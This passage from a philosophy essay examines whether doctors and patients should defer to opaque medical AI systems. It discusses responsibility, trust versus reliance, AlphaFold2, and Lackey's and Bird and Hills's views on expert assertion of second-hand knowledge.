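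This view is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. Suppose that none of the conditions holds, but the radiologist sees a faint shadow that worries him and the system gives a low score. The system processed the same image, so the shadow is not new evidence. His disagreement does not count as a conflicting authority either, because the system is an authority for him only if it is much better at this task than he is. Both Lange's rule and Zagzebski's view therefore imply that he should defer. The two views differ mainly when there is information that the system never had or signs that something has gone wrong with the system.

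Lange hopes that having to watch for these conditions will maintain experts' skills. The view also implies that few current systems deserve this kind of deference, since their makers would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it, and give users a way to notice when one of the conditions applies. Narrow systems for medical imaging come closest. The view applies poorly to systems that summarize research. A doctor who could read the research herself if she had time may use a system because it is faster, but that doesn't make it an authority for her. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly limits the authority of a summarizing tool to producing a draft that someone must check against the originals.

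### What the expert's word is then worth

If the radiologist lets the score pre-empt his judgment, he signs a letter to his patient that contains the system's verdict. She has only one opinion on whether her scan shows cancer, though she may think she has two, because his word adds nothing to the system's. He may still have helped by confirming that the system was suitable for women like her and by turning a number into a sentence she could understand. If the system is better than he is, she may also be safer than if he had trusted himself. But she is relying on the system's record, and the years he spent learning to read scans contribute very little.

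If instead he weighs the score against his own reasons, his opinion can add something, but only if he can tell good outputs from bad ones. He probably can when he knows about a lump that isn't in the system's data, but this is much less clear when he only has a bad feeling about a score. In the example of the 100 women, a radiologist who overrides the system on bad feelings alone might give his patients worse answers than one who never overrides it, despite the extra effort.

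The patient cannot tell which kind of radiologist she has. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can rely on an expert without believing what he says on his authority, and that identifying an expert is different from knowing when his judgment is authoritative. AI widens this gap, because a medical licence is evidence that the radiologist can read a mammogram, but not that he knows when to overrule a system that reads them better.

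### When deference carries over

A patient may defer to a doctor who in turn defers to an AI system. Whether this commits the patient to deferring to the AI system depends on what she defers to the doctor about.

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let *X* be the claim that the patient has cancer, and *E* the claim that the system's output gives *X* a probability of *s*. Write *p* for the patient's credences before she learns anything from the doctor or the system, and *d* for the doctor's whole set of credences before he sees the output. The patient does not know what *d* is. Now make two assumptions:

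- If the patient learned the doctor's whole set of credences, hers would match it, including his credences about the AI system. So for any relevant claim *A*, *p*(*A* given *d*) = *d*(*A*).
- The doctor defers to the system about *X*. So whatever else he thinks, *d*(*X* given *E*) = *s*.

Her credence in *X* given the output must then be *s* as well:

1. The doctor's credence in *X* given *E* is his credence in both together divided by his credence in *E*. Since he defers, *d*(*X* and *E*) = *s* × *d*(*E*).
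2. The patient matches the doctor on both of these claims. So *p*(*X* and *E* given *d*) = *s* × *p*(*E* given *d*).
3. This is true for every set of credences that she thinks he might have. Averaging over all of them, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, gives *p*(*X* and *E*) = *s* × *p*(*E*).
4. Dividing by *p*(*E*), which must be above zero, gives *p*(*X* given *E*) = *s*.

So if the output is 4%, her credence should be 4%, even if she never speaks to the doctor. Dividing both sides of the equation in step 2 by *p*(*E* given *d*) also shows that once she knows the output, her credence in *X* is *s* whatever the doctor's credences were, so learning them makes no further difference.

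The result also holds without such exact matching, when the patient would merely rather act on the doctor's estimates than on her own. The doctor expects a decision guided by the system to turn out at least as well as any choice he could fix in advance. If the patient trusts his estimates of how decisions will turn out, including decisions guided by AI, she should expect this too.

However, the argument fails if the patient defers to the doctor on medicine but not on how good the AI system is. Step 2 requires her to share his view of how the system's outputs correlate with cancer, which is a view of how good the system is. Suppose the doctor thinks that 10% of patients like her have cancer, and she accepts this. The system gives one patient in five a probability of 30% and the others 5%, which averages out at 10%. The doctor trusts these outputs completely, so when the system gives her 30%,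 his credence is 30%. She thinks the outputs are equally likely to be as good as he believes or to be unrelated to cancer. In the first case her probability of cancer is 30%, and in the second it is still 10%. An output of 30% is equally likely in both cases, so she can't use it to judge which one she is in. Her credence should therefore be 20%, halfway between the two, even though she agrees with the doctor about everything medical.

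Her doubt may be reasonable. A good diagnostician may know little about how often a particular system's scores are right. The doctors who used Epic's sepsis model before the Michigan test had only the company's figures to go on. But a patient rarely hears the doctor's medical judgment separately from his opinion of the system. He has already combined them when he tells her "about 30%", or just "we should do a biopsy". If she accepts what he tells her, she also accepts his opinion of the system, and if nobody mentioned a system, she does not know there is anything to discount.

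### Whether AI systems are enough like experts

In 2026 philosophers began to argue about the comparison between human experts and AI systems. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) argues against the idea that both deserve the same blind trust because both are "black boxes" to laypeople. In a conference talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to presenting AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

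The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from opacity alone, since fortune-tellers are opaque too. But Ross argues from the institutions that vouch for experts, and cites opacity only to show that people can do without transparency when such institutions exist. To defeat this argument, a critic would have to show that nothing similar could vouch for an AI system. The best reason to think so is that no examiner can follow the system's reasoning.

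Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. If so, they can largely avoid another criticism, made in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), that expertise requires a relation to understanding that accurate prediction does not supply. Majszak and Sartori also suggest that AI may be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly describes measuring instruments that learn, and so take over inferences that scientists used to make, without being agents in any strong sense. This fits the mammogram system rather well. The radiologist needs to know who tested it and on which patients, as he would with any instrument. But its score can also contradict his own reading of the scan, as a colleague's opinion might,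 and a potassium reading seldom puts a doctor in that position.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI should still be regarded as a tool. They hold that medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes and tests them against experience. Medical AI instead finds statistically accurate correlations. As long as medicine looks for causes, they argue, AI must be subject to the authority of medical practice and cannot be an authority itself.

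Their argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. To choose between surgery and a drug, a doctor has to know what each would do to the patient, and a correlation in past records can mislead her badly, for example if surgeons operated only on the healthier patients. To learn whether a scan shows cancer, she needs only a sign that reliably accompanies cancer, whatever the reason. Besides, calling the system a tool doesn't settle what a radiologist should do when it is right more often than he is, so the track-record argument still applies to him.

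A different objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Replying to Hauswald, Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that large language models, the systems that compose text, cannot be epistemic authorities if they can neither take responsibility nor be held accountable for what they produce.

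## The view that someone must be able to answer for the claim

Mizrahi's complaint that nobody can hold a language model accountable reflects an older distinction between relying on something and trusting someone. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. If a climber's rope breaks, she may be badly hurt, but the rope has not wronged her. A patient who trusts her doctor also expects good results, but if he makes up a test result, she has a grievance against him. From here on, "trust" means counting on someone whom others can hold responsible, and "reliance" means counting on something to work. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) write in *Foundation models for research* that science needs both: scientists and the public have to trust experts, and experts have to rely on instruments.

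Some philosophers accept that an AI system may be right more often than any doctor, but conclude that its reliability is not enough. A patient can check neither the system's answer nor its record, so she depends on other people having been honest and careful about both. On this view, a testimonial chain is sound only if every opaque link has someone who understands it and can answer for it. The radiologist in the mammogram example can answer for how he read the scan, and the hospital can answer for the X-ray machine, but it is less clear who can answer for the AI system's score.

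### Koskinen's argument

The fullest version of the view is Koskinen's, which is about science rather than medicine. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists cannot check much of what their colleagues tell them, so they have to trust them, and mere reliance is not enough.
2. Only agents who can take responsibility for what they do are proper objects of trust. Instruments are not agents.
3. A scientist may still use an instrument that she does not understand, provided that somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
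4. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands an essentially opaque AI system.
5. So nobody can take informed responsibility for such a system, and scientists who depend on it depend on something that no trustworthy person covers.

Peer review and similar checks do not remove the need for trust, because they only work if reviewers are honest and scientists keep truthful records. Scientists also make choices that accuracy alone does not settle. Koskinen takes this point from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, who argues that scientists have to trade some risks against others, and that their colleagues must trust them to do so acceptably. For example, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to detect one more cancer. Koskinen's account of instruments describes how people already treat ordinary technology. Someone who crosses a bridge she could not have designed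 trusts the engineers who built it.

Koskinen uses a sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues to show how opaque systems can surprise their own developers. The sticker, a small, round jumble of colours, was made to attack image classifiers. When someone photographs a scene containing it, the classifiers label the image a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. Nobody is entirely sure why this works. Developers can guard against the sticker now that they know about it, but before the attack they could not have vouched that their systems had no such flaw.

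One way out would be to treat the scientist and the system as a single knower, much as some philosophers treat a forgetful man and his notebook. The scientist would then answer for the whole. But Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who are sympathetic to this idea, require that the human can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that a scientist will probably notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss a subtler mistake that matters as much. Similarly, a radiologist would notice if the system marked a pacemaker as a tumour, but probably not if it gave a low score to a cancer he had missed himself.

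Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account of science that fits both its need for trust and its use of opaque systems, but does not conclude that scientists should stop using AI. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes the practice well, but objects that its defenders do not discuss responsibility.

### Whether answering for a tool requires understanding it

In reply, Peters (2024) points out in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that scientists can often avoid opaque systems. When the data come in neat columns with meaningful labels, simple models that people can follow often predict as well as complex ones. This helps when a hospital calculates a risk score from age and blood pressure, but it helps much less with mammograms, which reach the system as millions of brightness values.

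Peters mainly objects that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either understanding everything inside it that led to its output, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He thinks monitoring and control are enough. The parents of a three-year-old do not know what goes on in his brain, which is more complex than any AI system, but if he damages someone's property, they usually have to answer for it.

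The example supports a weaker conclusion than Peters draws from it. In many countries, parents are liable for damage their child causes only if they failed to supervise the child. Even where parents must pay regardless, paying for a broken window is different from vouching for what a child says. Parents can apologize for a child's false claim, but their responsibility for the child gives nobody a reason to believe the claim.

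Koskinen draws a similar distinction in a reply that Peters (2024) quotes and disputes in *Living with Uncertainty*. In Koskinen's view, developers can be morally to blame, and sometimes legally liable, for building a tool even if they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for what it does. This also seems to answer Peters's worry that Koskinen's argument lets developers off, because a company has more to answer for if nobody can vouch for the system it sells.

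Peters's better argument is that a researcher's mind is opaque too, even to the researcher. If people could answer for a conclusion only by understanding everything that led to it, nobody could answer for any human conclusion. Koskinen replies that scientists can publicly give others what they need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, and that this need not match what went on in the scientists' heads. Peters then imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She points to protein deposits in one region, describes her training on thousands of scans, and mentions that her past readings have been highly accurate. Peters thinks software can offer something similar for an opaque system by highlighting the features that most affected its output and reporting its training and accuracy. Developers can test the highlighting, for example by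 masking the highlighted area and checking whether the system does worse.

This reply addresses Koskinen's argument. Peters accepts that science requires trust between people and that a good record is not enough by itself, and disputes only how much understanding it takes to deserve trust. But a colleague can look at the neuroradiologist's deposit and disagree with her about it. When software highlights a patch of a mammogram, however, the highlight shows only where the system's answer came from, so a colleague who sees nothing unusual there has learned little about whether the answer is right.

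Peters also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, depending on how uncertain people are about the system. This seems more plausible than an all-or-nothing rule, since probably no engineer knows everything about a bridge either. A developer's word would then justify a lot of trust in some systems and little in others. A patient could not tell which systems are which, though an expert might.

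### AlphaFold2

Biologists already depend heavily on AlphaFold2, a system that nobody fully understands. DeepMind presented it in 2020, and it has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of about 200 million proteins from their amino acid sequences. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses it as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that people who depend on an opaque system do not need to trust anyone who understands it, as long as trustworthy researchers have shown by testing that it is reliable for the purpose at hand.

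The tests of AlphaFold2 were unusually good. In a 2020 competition, the organizers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For about two-thirds of the proteins, AlphaFold2's predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory methods. The system also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so a biologist can see which parts to treat with caution.

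Ortmann's appeal to reliability still depends on trustworthy people, but they are the people who test a system rather than those who understand it. This directly challenges Koskinen's third premise, and the challenge seems to succeed for AlphaFold2. A biologist who uses a predicted structure has good reason to believe it, even though the only people who can answer for the system are those who built and tested it, and they cannot say how it gets from sequence to shape.

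Not everyone thinks a good record is enough to make predictions scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out that laboratories have not tested most of AlphaFold's predictions individually, and argues that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless scientists can derive them from established principles. But it still counts AlphaFold as a producer of scientific knowledge, and accepts that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. Someone can therefore disagree with Koskinen and still hold a fairly demanding view of science.

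It is less clear how far the AlphaFold2 example extends to medicine. If AlphaFold2 gets a protein wrong, a laboratory can measure the shape before anyone designs a drug around it, but a wrong mammogram score may go unnoticed for two years. Wilholt's point about values also matters more for mammograms. People choose the cut-off between a clear result and a recall, and they can answer for that choice. But the system may also miss more cancers in some groups of women than in others. Testers will find this out only if they compare those groups, so Ortmann's reply works only for the comparisons they have made.

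### Reliable but not trustworthy

The best-known version of the argument in medicine is Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, which compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again. The patient, Brendan, has a painful chronic illness. His doctor has supported him through it for 15 years, and when the pain gets worse he is confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that he believes his doctor has goodwill towards him or takes his interests as her own, and others by saying that he thinks she *ought* to help. An AI system has no goodwill, and it makes no sense to blame it for a wrong diagnosis. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy.

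Hatherley thinks this would matter little if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor who interprets it. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients will then depend on the system for judgments they used to get from a person they trusted. Hatherley fears this will make the relationship between doctor and patient shallower, and notes that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and follow treatment.

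Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections. One is that Hatherley overlooks the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's account of trust. In that account, calling a machine trustworthy means that people believe it will do what they expect of it. This objection doesn't answer Hatherley, who can agree that machines are trustworthy in that sense and still say they lack what Brendan's doctor has.

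Mainz also asks why any of this matters, since people mostly want accurate and consistent results from medical AI. He compares criticizing AI for being untrustworthy to criticizing a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. This objection also shifts from trust to reliability, but Mainz makes the shift openly and gives a reason for it. It would be a good answer if patients could see for themselves how reliable a system is. They usually cannot, so they have to *trust* someone to look into it and tell them honestly.

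Finally, Mainz denies that trusting someone creates an obligation. In his example, a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness will survive surgery only with a transfusion of his daughter's blood. He refuses, and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust morally obliges the doctor to keep quiet. He may be right, but Hatherley's argument does not depend on trust creating obligations. A doctor's duty to take care comes from her job, and she owes it even to a patient who distrusts her, whereas an AI system has no duty of that kind.

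Some evidence suggests that patients agree with Hatherley. In the interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients based their trust in AI on the expertise and accountability of health professionals and on their own good experiences with them, which for one man included a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment for his shoulder. Some of the patients in *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* wanted doctors to take responsibility for AI and decide whether and when to use it. Such interviews show whom patients trust, but not whether they are right to. A successful hernia operation is evidence of the surgeon's skill, but it is hardly any evidence of how well software diagnoses prostate cancer.

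### Trusting the makers through the machine

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, tries to preserve a role for responsibility without attributing goodwill to software. Suppose a doctor used to decide for herself whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment, and now relies mostly on a colour-coded risk score. In Nickel's terms, she has given the system discretion, the authority to settle a question that rules and evidence leave open. This counts as trust if she does it because she expects the system to perform well and also thinks that it should, given its purpose. The people who design and deploy the system are obliged to make it perform well.

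The doctor will probably never meet these people. Nickel compares her to someone quarantined at home who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. For her trust to be sound, he says, she should know which question she is handing over and have good reasons for doing so, such as evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does. The system's authority should also stop at that question. If managers secretly use the same software to compare doctors' performance, her trust is unsound, because she does not know everything the system is for.

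Nickel's account answers Hatherley's argument better than Mainz's does, because it identifies people whom a doctor can blame if the system fails. It answers only half of Koskinen's argument, because the developers can owe the doctor a system that works but still cannot say why it gave a particular patient a high score. Nickel accepts this, since he agrees with Durán and Jongsma that a doctor can have good reason to rely on an opaque system. He also addresses the fear that AI will displace doctors by mentioning roles it could not easily take over, such as doing research and managing a patient's care. Doctors in these roles would still deserve trust, though perhaps no longer for their diagnoses.

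### The doctor as a stand-in

A patient who wants an explanation will go to her doctor, since she does not know who the developers are. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) say in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship* that this puts the doctor in a difficult position. They describe a "reliability gap", where a system is so opaque that neither the doctor nor the patient can independently verify how reliable it is. The patient deals with the gap by trusting the doctor in place of evidence, which the doctor does not have either.

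The doctor would have to answer a long list of questions to close the gap herself. Buhr and colleagues set these out in a table, and they include whether the training data contain historical biases, whether the system works on data unlike its training data, and whether its makers have kept it up to date. Few doctors are experts in AI, and few could find all of this out.

The burden on the doctor depends on the system. Buhr and colleagues discuss one that tells melanoma from harmless moles, one that predicts Alzheimer's disease, and a psychotherapy chatbot. A dermatologist can look at the mole and send it to a laboratory, but it may take years to find out whether a prediction of Alzheimer's was right. With the chatbot, the doctor is largely absent. They conclude that trust in the doctor matters more the more autonomous and opaque a system is, and that this could put too great a burden on her.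 Patients may also trust her less once she uses AI. In an online experiment by Riedl and colleagues, which Buhr and colleagues cite, people trusted a doctor working alone more than a doctor working with AI.

The problem is worse because many patients barely know the doctor concerned. Onder, Rudra and colleagues point out in *Trust Over Time* that trust in medicine has traditionally grown through repeated contact. Brendan has had 15 years to form an opinion of his doctor, but the woman in the mammogram example has probably never met her radiologist, so her trust is mostly in the hospital and the profession.

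Buhr and colleagues show that someone can be responsible for an answer without being able to assess it. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* warns that doctors may become "mere conveyors" of what AI systems produce. A patient who trusts such a doctor still has someone to blame if things go wrong. Whether she also has a better reason to believe the doctor depends on how testimony works.

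### What a doctor gives her word on

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman both argued in 2005 that responsibility makes testimony special. Suppose a woman finds her husband's wet umbrella in the hall. The umbrella is evidence that it has been raining, but much weaker evidence if she learns that he put it there to make her think so. When he *tells* her that it has been raining, he also intends her to believe it, but this does not weaken her reason to believe him. Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs from ordinary evidence. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, which entitles the hearer to the belief if the speaker deserves that trust. Philosophers call this the assurance theory of testimony. On this theory, an AI system's score can only be evidence, like the umbrella,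 because the system cannot take responsibility for the score being right.

Lackey and other critics object that an eavesdropper seems to have as good a reason to believe the husband as his wife does, though he assured only her. And if he is usually wrong about the weather, even a sincere assurance gives her little reason to believe him. Reliability therefore seems to matter more than the assurance theory allows. Its defenders can reply that only the wife has the right to refer a challenge back to him. If someone doubts that it rained, she can say "ask my husband", and he owes her an answer.

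A patient can do the same with her radiologist. What he can answer for depends on what he did, and there are at least three possibilities:

- He can give his word that the system produced a low score. He can answer for this completely, but it is not what the patient wanted to know.
- He can give his word that it was sensible to use the system for her, because the scan was clear and someone he trusts had tested the system on similar women. He can answer for this if he has looked into it.
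- He can give his word that her scan shows no sign of cancer. He can answer for this if he read the scan carefully himself and would say the same without the score.

The letter in the example makes only the last of these claims. If the radiologist only glanced at the scan and relied on the system's score, he has vouched for more than he can answer for, even if the system is excellent. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. If they are right, he may not even know that what he wrote is true.

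The radiologist could instead try to take responsibility as a shop does when it guarantees a fridge that none of its staff could build. The guarantee gives the customer some reason to think the fridge will last, because the shop loses money if it breaks. Similarly, a patient might reason that a radiologist who could lose his licence will have been careful. That is a good reason if the threat really does make experts check, but it is evidence about his incentives. Moran had in mind more than a guarantor's duty to pay when things go wrong. Someone who gives his word must also be able to respond when the hearer asks why she should believe him.

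A more promising idea is to divide the responsibility. The developers answer for how they built the system, the testers for its record at this hospital, and the radiologist for using it on this patient. Responsibility for a potassium test result is divided in much the same way, and patients have little reason to complain. If that division is good enough for a potassium test, Koskinen's demand that somebody fully understand each link is too strong, at least for systems well tested on similar patients.

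The two cases differ after a mistake. When a potassium result is wrong, the laboratory can often find out why. For instance, red cells may have burst in the tube and released their potassium, and staff can then take a new sample and handle it more gently. When an opaque system gives a low score to a woman with cancer, the developers, the testers and the radiologist may all truthfully say that they did their part, but perhaps none of them can tell her why the system missed the cancer or whether it will miss the same thing in the next woman.

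## The view that an expert should be able to explain what she asserts

A hospital can make a named doctor responsible for every AI result it sends out, but she may still be unable to explain to a patient why he got his result. Some philosophers think that she therefore should not state the result as a fact. In their view, even when a claim is true and an expert has good grounds for believing it, she should assert it to a layperson only if she can give at least part of the reason for it.

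### Lackey's oncologist

Jennifer Lackey supports the view with a case she published in 2011. Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience, has ordered an ultrasound and an MRI scan for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer, not what the scans showed or how she reached her conclusion. Nancy is reliable, and her diagnosis is correct. Matilda then tells Derek, purely on Nancy's word, that he has pancreatic cancer.

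Lackey calls Matilda's knowledge "isolated second-hand knowledge". It is second-hand because it comes only from someone else's word, and isolated because Matilda knows little or nothing else that bears on whether it is true. If Nancy had talked her through the scans, Matilda's knowledge would still be second-hand but no longer isolated.

Lackey thinks Matilda knows Derek has cancer but is not in a position to tell him so flatly. If he asks how large the tumour is, or why she thinks it is cancer, she can answer only that somebody told her. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, quotes Lackey's later remark that Derek could then feel "epistemically cheated". Matilda's duty to be able to explain the diagnosis comes with her role as his oncologist, so, confidentiality aside, she could mention it to her husband over dinner without doing anything wrong.

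Lackey thinks a disclaimer would not help. Benton's *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* reports her view that Derek could still resent Matilda if Matilda added that she had not seen his results. If Lackey is right, mentioning the AI system does not excuse a doctor who relays its diagnosis.

Lackey does not require experts to believe what they say. Her creationist teacher doesn't, and neither does the paediatrician in another of her examples. He loses his faith in vaccines when his daughter is diagnosed with autism, but he knows the evidence shows no link between vaccines and autism, so he tells parents there is none, and Lackey approves. Benton finds it odd that an expert with evidence but no belief may speak while an expert with knowledge but no evidence may not. The two verdicts are consistent, though, if an expert's duty to laypeople is to speak from a grasp of the evidence.

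### An AI system in the student's place

Suppose that software, rather than Nancy, reads Derek's scans and reports pancreatic cancer without marking anything. Matilda is now worse placed in at least one way. If Nancy had read the scans, she would have reasons for her report, and Matilda could phone her during the appointment and learn that a mass in the pancreas is narrowing a duct. If it turned out that Nancy had barely looked at the scans, her supervisors could make her explain herself and could fail her, which nobody can do to the software.

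*When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that doctors have always relied on colleagues whose reasoning they could not fully inspect, but argues that a colleague's opacity differs from a model's. The differences include whether anyone can question the source and hold it accountable. The paper responds to Bearman and Ajjawi, who think people should learn to work with opacity and stop trying to see inside the black box, because human expertise is just as untraceable.

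Matilda could ask the system to explain its diagnosis, and many systems will produce an explanation. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about a narrowed duct and recent weight loss, but it may have reached its diagnosis in some other way. Other software highlights influential features, but even Alex London, who defends opaque medical AI, warns that the relation between such features and the output "can be both indirect and fragile". If Matilda gives Derek the system's explanation as the reason for his diagnosis, she may be telling him something false about how the system reached it.

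That matters less if she can check the account against the scans. If the account includes a narrowed duct and Matilda sees it on the scans, she has a reason of her own, whatever led the system to its answer, and her knowledge is no longer isolated. Lackey's complaint therefore applies mainly to AI results that come with no reasons, or with reasons the expert cannot check or hasn't checked.

### Bird and Hills's reply

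In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) argue that experts in medicine and science may assert whatever they know, including isolated second-hand knowledge. They do not share Lackey's intuition about Matilda and offer cases that suggest the opposite.

In one, a family doctor called Mary orders blood tests for David because she fears he still has a viral infection. The laboratory reports that he is anaemic, which she had no reason to suspect, and she tells him so. Although she is a medical expert and her knowledge is second-hand and isolated, she seems to have done nothing wrong.

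Lackey could answer that Mary is not expert enough to interpret the blood sample. So Bird and Hills turn to Sarah, a haematologist (a specialist in blood) who has that expertise. Her laboratory analyses the straightforward samples and sends her only the results. When a sample is hard to interpret, it sends her the data as well. She would reach the same result on every straightforward sample, so checking them would waste her time. Jonathan's sample is straightforward, and Sarah tells him that he is anaemic. It would be strange if she could properly tell him this only when the laboratory had found his sample hard to interpret.

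Bird and Hills also discuss experts who testify before a committee. In Lackey's original case, a NASA manager called Smith has neglected his duties. He tells a congressional committee that the failure of an O-ring, a type of seal, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and he knows this only because a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills allow that the committee may feel cheated, but they deny that Smith's being an expert explains it. They compare him with two others:

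- Jones is testifying about a proposed nuclear reactor and mentions Challenger as an example of what can happen to O-rings. She knows the cause of the disaster only from colleagues who studied it. Nobody would object.
- Smythe is in the audience when the intended witness falls ill, and the committee calls on him instead. He repeats what that witness, a very thorough investigator, told him earlier. The committee may be disappointed, but Smythe has not cheated it.

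The committee had invited Smith in advance to apply his expertise to this question. Bird and Hills conclude that his duty came from that arrangement and not from his expertise. They think something similar may explain why people disagree about Matilda. A patient who pays a specialist privately expects the specialist to do the work, while a patient of a public health service relies on the service as a whole and cares less about who read the scan. Bird and Hills use a public service and suspect that this shaped their intuitions.

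They also suggest that when Smith relays a colleague's word, the committee learns why the shuttle broke up but is in no position to know that it has. It chose Smith for his credentials, which show that he is good at engineering but not that he is a good judge of whom to believe. Patients are in much the same position when their doctor relays an AI system's verdict, since her licence doesn't show that she is a good judge of whether to believe it.

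On this account, much depends on what an expert's clients have reason to expect. A woman who goes for a mammogram wants to know whether she has signs of breast cancer. If the screening programme let her think that a radiologist would study her scan to find out, she has reason to complain when he simply passes on a score from the software. She has much less reason to complain if the programme told her beforehand that software does most of the reading. Bird and Hills can therefore treat honest disclosure as a remedy, which Lackey cannot.

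### The awkward conversation and the division of labour

Bird and Hills also try to show that Lackey's rule has absurd results. They imagine Derek pressing Matilda for an answer. The rule forbids her to tell him that he has cancer. But it allows her to tell him that Nancy's analysis indicates cancer and that Nancy is highly reliable, since she learned this from the hospital's statistics and it isn't a question of oncology. So she may say that Nancy knows he has cancer, and agree that if Nancy knows it, it is true. Derek can then conclude that he has cancer, but Matilda is still not allowed to say so.

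The argument assumes that anyone entitled to assert some claims is also entitled to assert what she knows follows from them. Lackey could reject this. "Nancy read your scans, and she is nearly always right" gives Derek much the same information as "you have cancer", but he also learns where the diagnosis came from, so he knows whom to question. The same is true of "the system gave your scan a high score". A doctor who says this instead of stating the diagnosis herself is not claiming to understand the evidence better than she does.

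Bird and Hills argue mainly from the way science works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, briefed the public on deaths, new variants and vaccines, using analysis done almost entirely by other people. Critics attacked him for many things, but not for relying on others' analysis. Bird and Hills also imagine Fabiola, a senior physicist who wants to know whether *q* is true. One of her teams shows by experiment that *p* is true, and another proves that *p* implies *q* through many separate sub-proofs. Fabiola announces all three results. She could check her teams' work, but it would take weeks, and she would probably be less reliable than they were. Systematic reviews in medicine rely entirely on other people's findings. If experts may not assert isolated second-hand knowledge, then much of the best science consists of claims that scientists should not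 have made.

This is a convincing case against requiring every expert to have the reasons herself. It gives less support to relying on opaque AI, because in all these examples somebody has the reasons. A journalist who doubted one of Whitty's figures could have traced it to the analysts who produced it, and they could have defended it. Fabiola's sub-teams can show their experiments and proofs. When an AI system scores a mammogram without marking any area of the image, nobody has reasons of that kind. Defenders of such a system also need to argue that its test record can replace those reasons, as proponents of the instrument view claim.

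### Other replies to Lackey

Some philosophers think that Matilda does not know Derek has cancer. Bird and Hills attribute this reply to Mona Simion, who holds that Matilda has too little evidence, and who notes that people might not object if a senior colleague had read the scans. Anderson also argues that Matilda lacks this knowledge. If Derek asks whether he will need surgery or whether the cancer is likely to spread, Matilda can only say that she doesn't know, and Anderson concludes that she doesn't know he has cancer either. This standard is too strict, since people often know that a friend has cancer without knowing its stage. But Simion's worry about evidence does apply to AI, and it resembles the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that opaque systems undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

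Benton thinks the case is too unstable to support any conclusion. If Nancy comes to the appointment, Matilda can say the same words on the same basis, and nothing seems wrong, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Matilda's evidence has not changed, so the problem cannot have been that she lacked evidence. Benton also points out that readers may differ in what they assume Derek wants. If he wants the opinion of any competent oncologist, and Nancy is one (as she is in a later version of the case), he has received it, but if he wants Matilda's own opinion, she has misled him.

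Benton considers a weaker rule, that an expert should assert something only if she has good reason to think someone present can explain it. He rejects even this as too strict, because Matilda could give Derek the diagnosis, admit that she has not reviewed the results, and book another appointment to go through them. But a second appointment helps only if someone will be able to explain the diagnosis by then. That is likely if the diagnosis rests on a mass that a radiologist can point to, but unlikely if it rests on a score alone. The best version of the view seems to be the weaker rule, relaxed so that the explanation can come at a later appointment. This version permits everything that Mary, Sarah and Whitty do, but still counts against flatly asserting a result that nobody can explain.

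In a footnote, Benton asks whether it would also be improper for Matilda to tell Derek, on Nancy's word, that he does *not* have cancer. Most people would probably mind this less. The letter to the woman in the mammogram example gives the same kind of good news, so she is unlikely to ask for reasons, although a wrong all-clear could delay her treatment by two years.

Joshua DiPaolo sides with Lackey, arguing that people who speak as experts must ground what they say in their expertise. A radiologist could perhaps meet this requirement by being an expert on the AI system as well as on breasts. Carter and Gordon (2011) also side with Lackey in *Norms of Assertion*, arguing that some assertions require understanding and not just knowledge. Bird and Hills deny that Matilda's diagnosis requires understanding, but leave open whether ethical and aesthetic judgments do.

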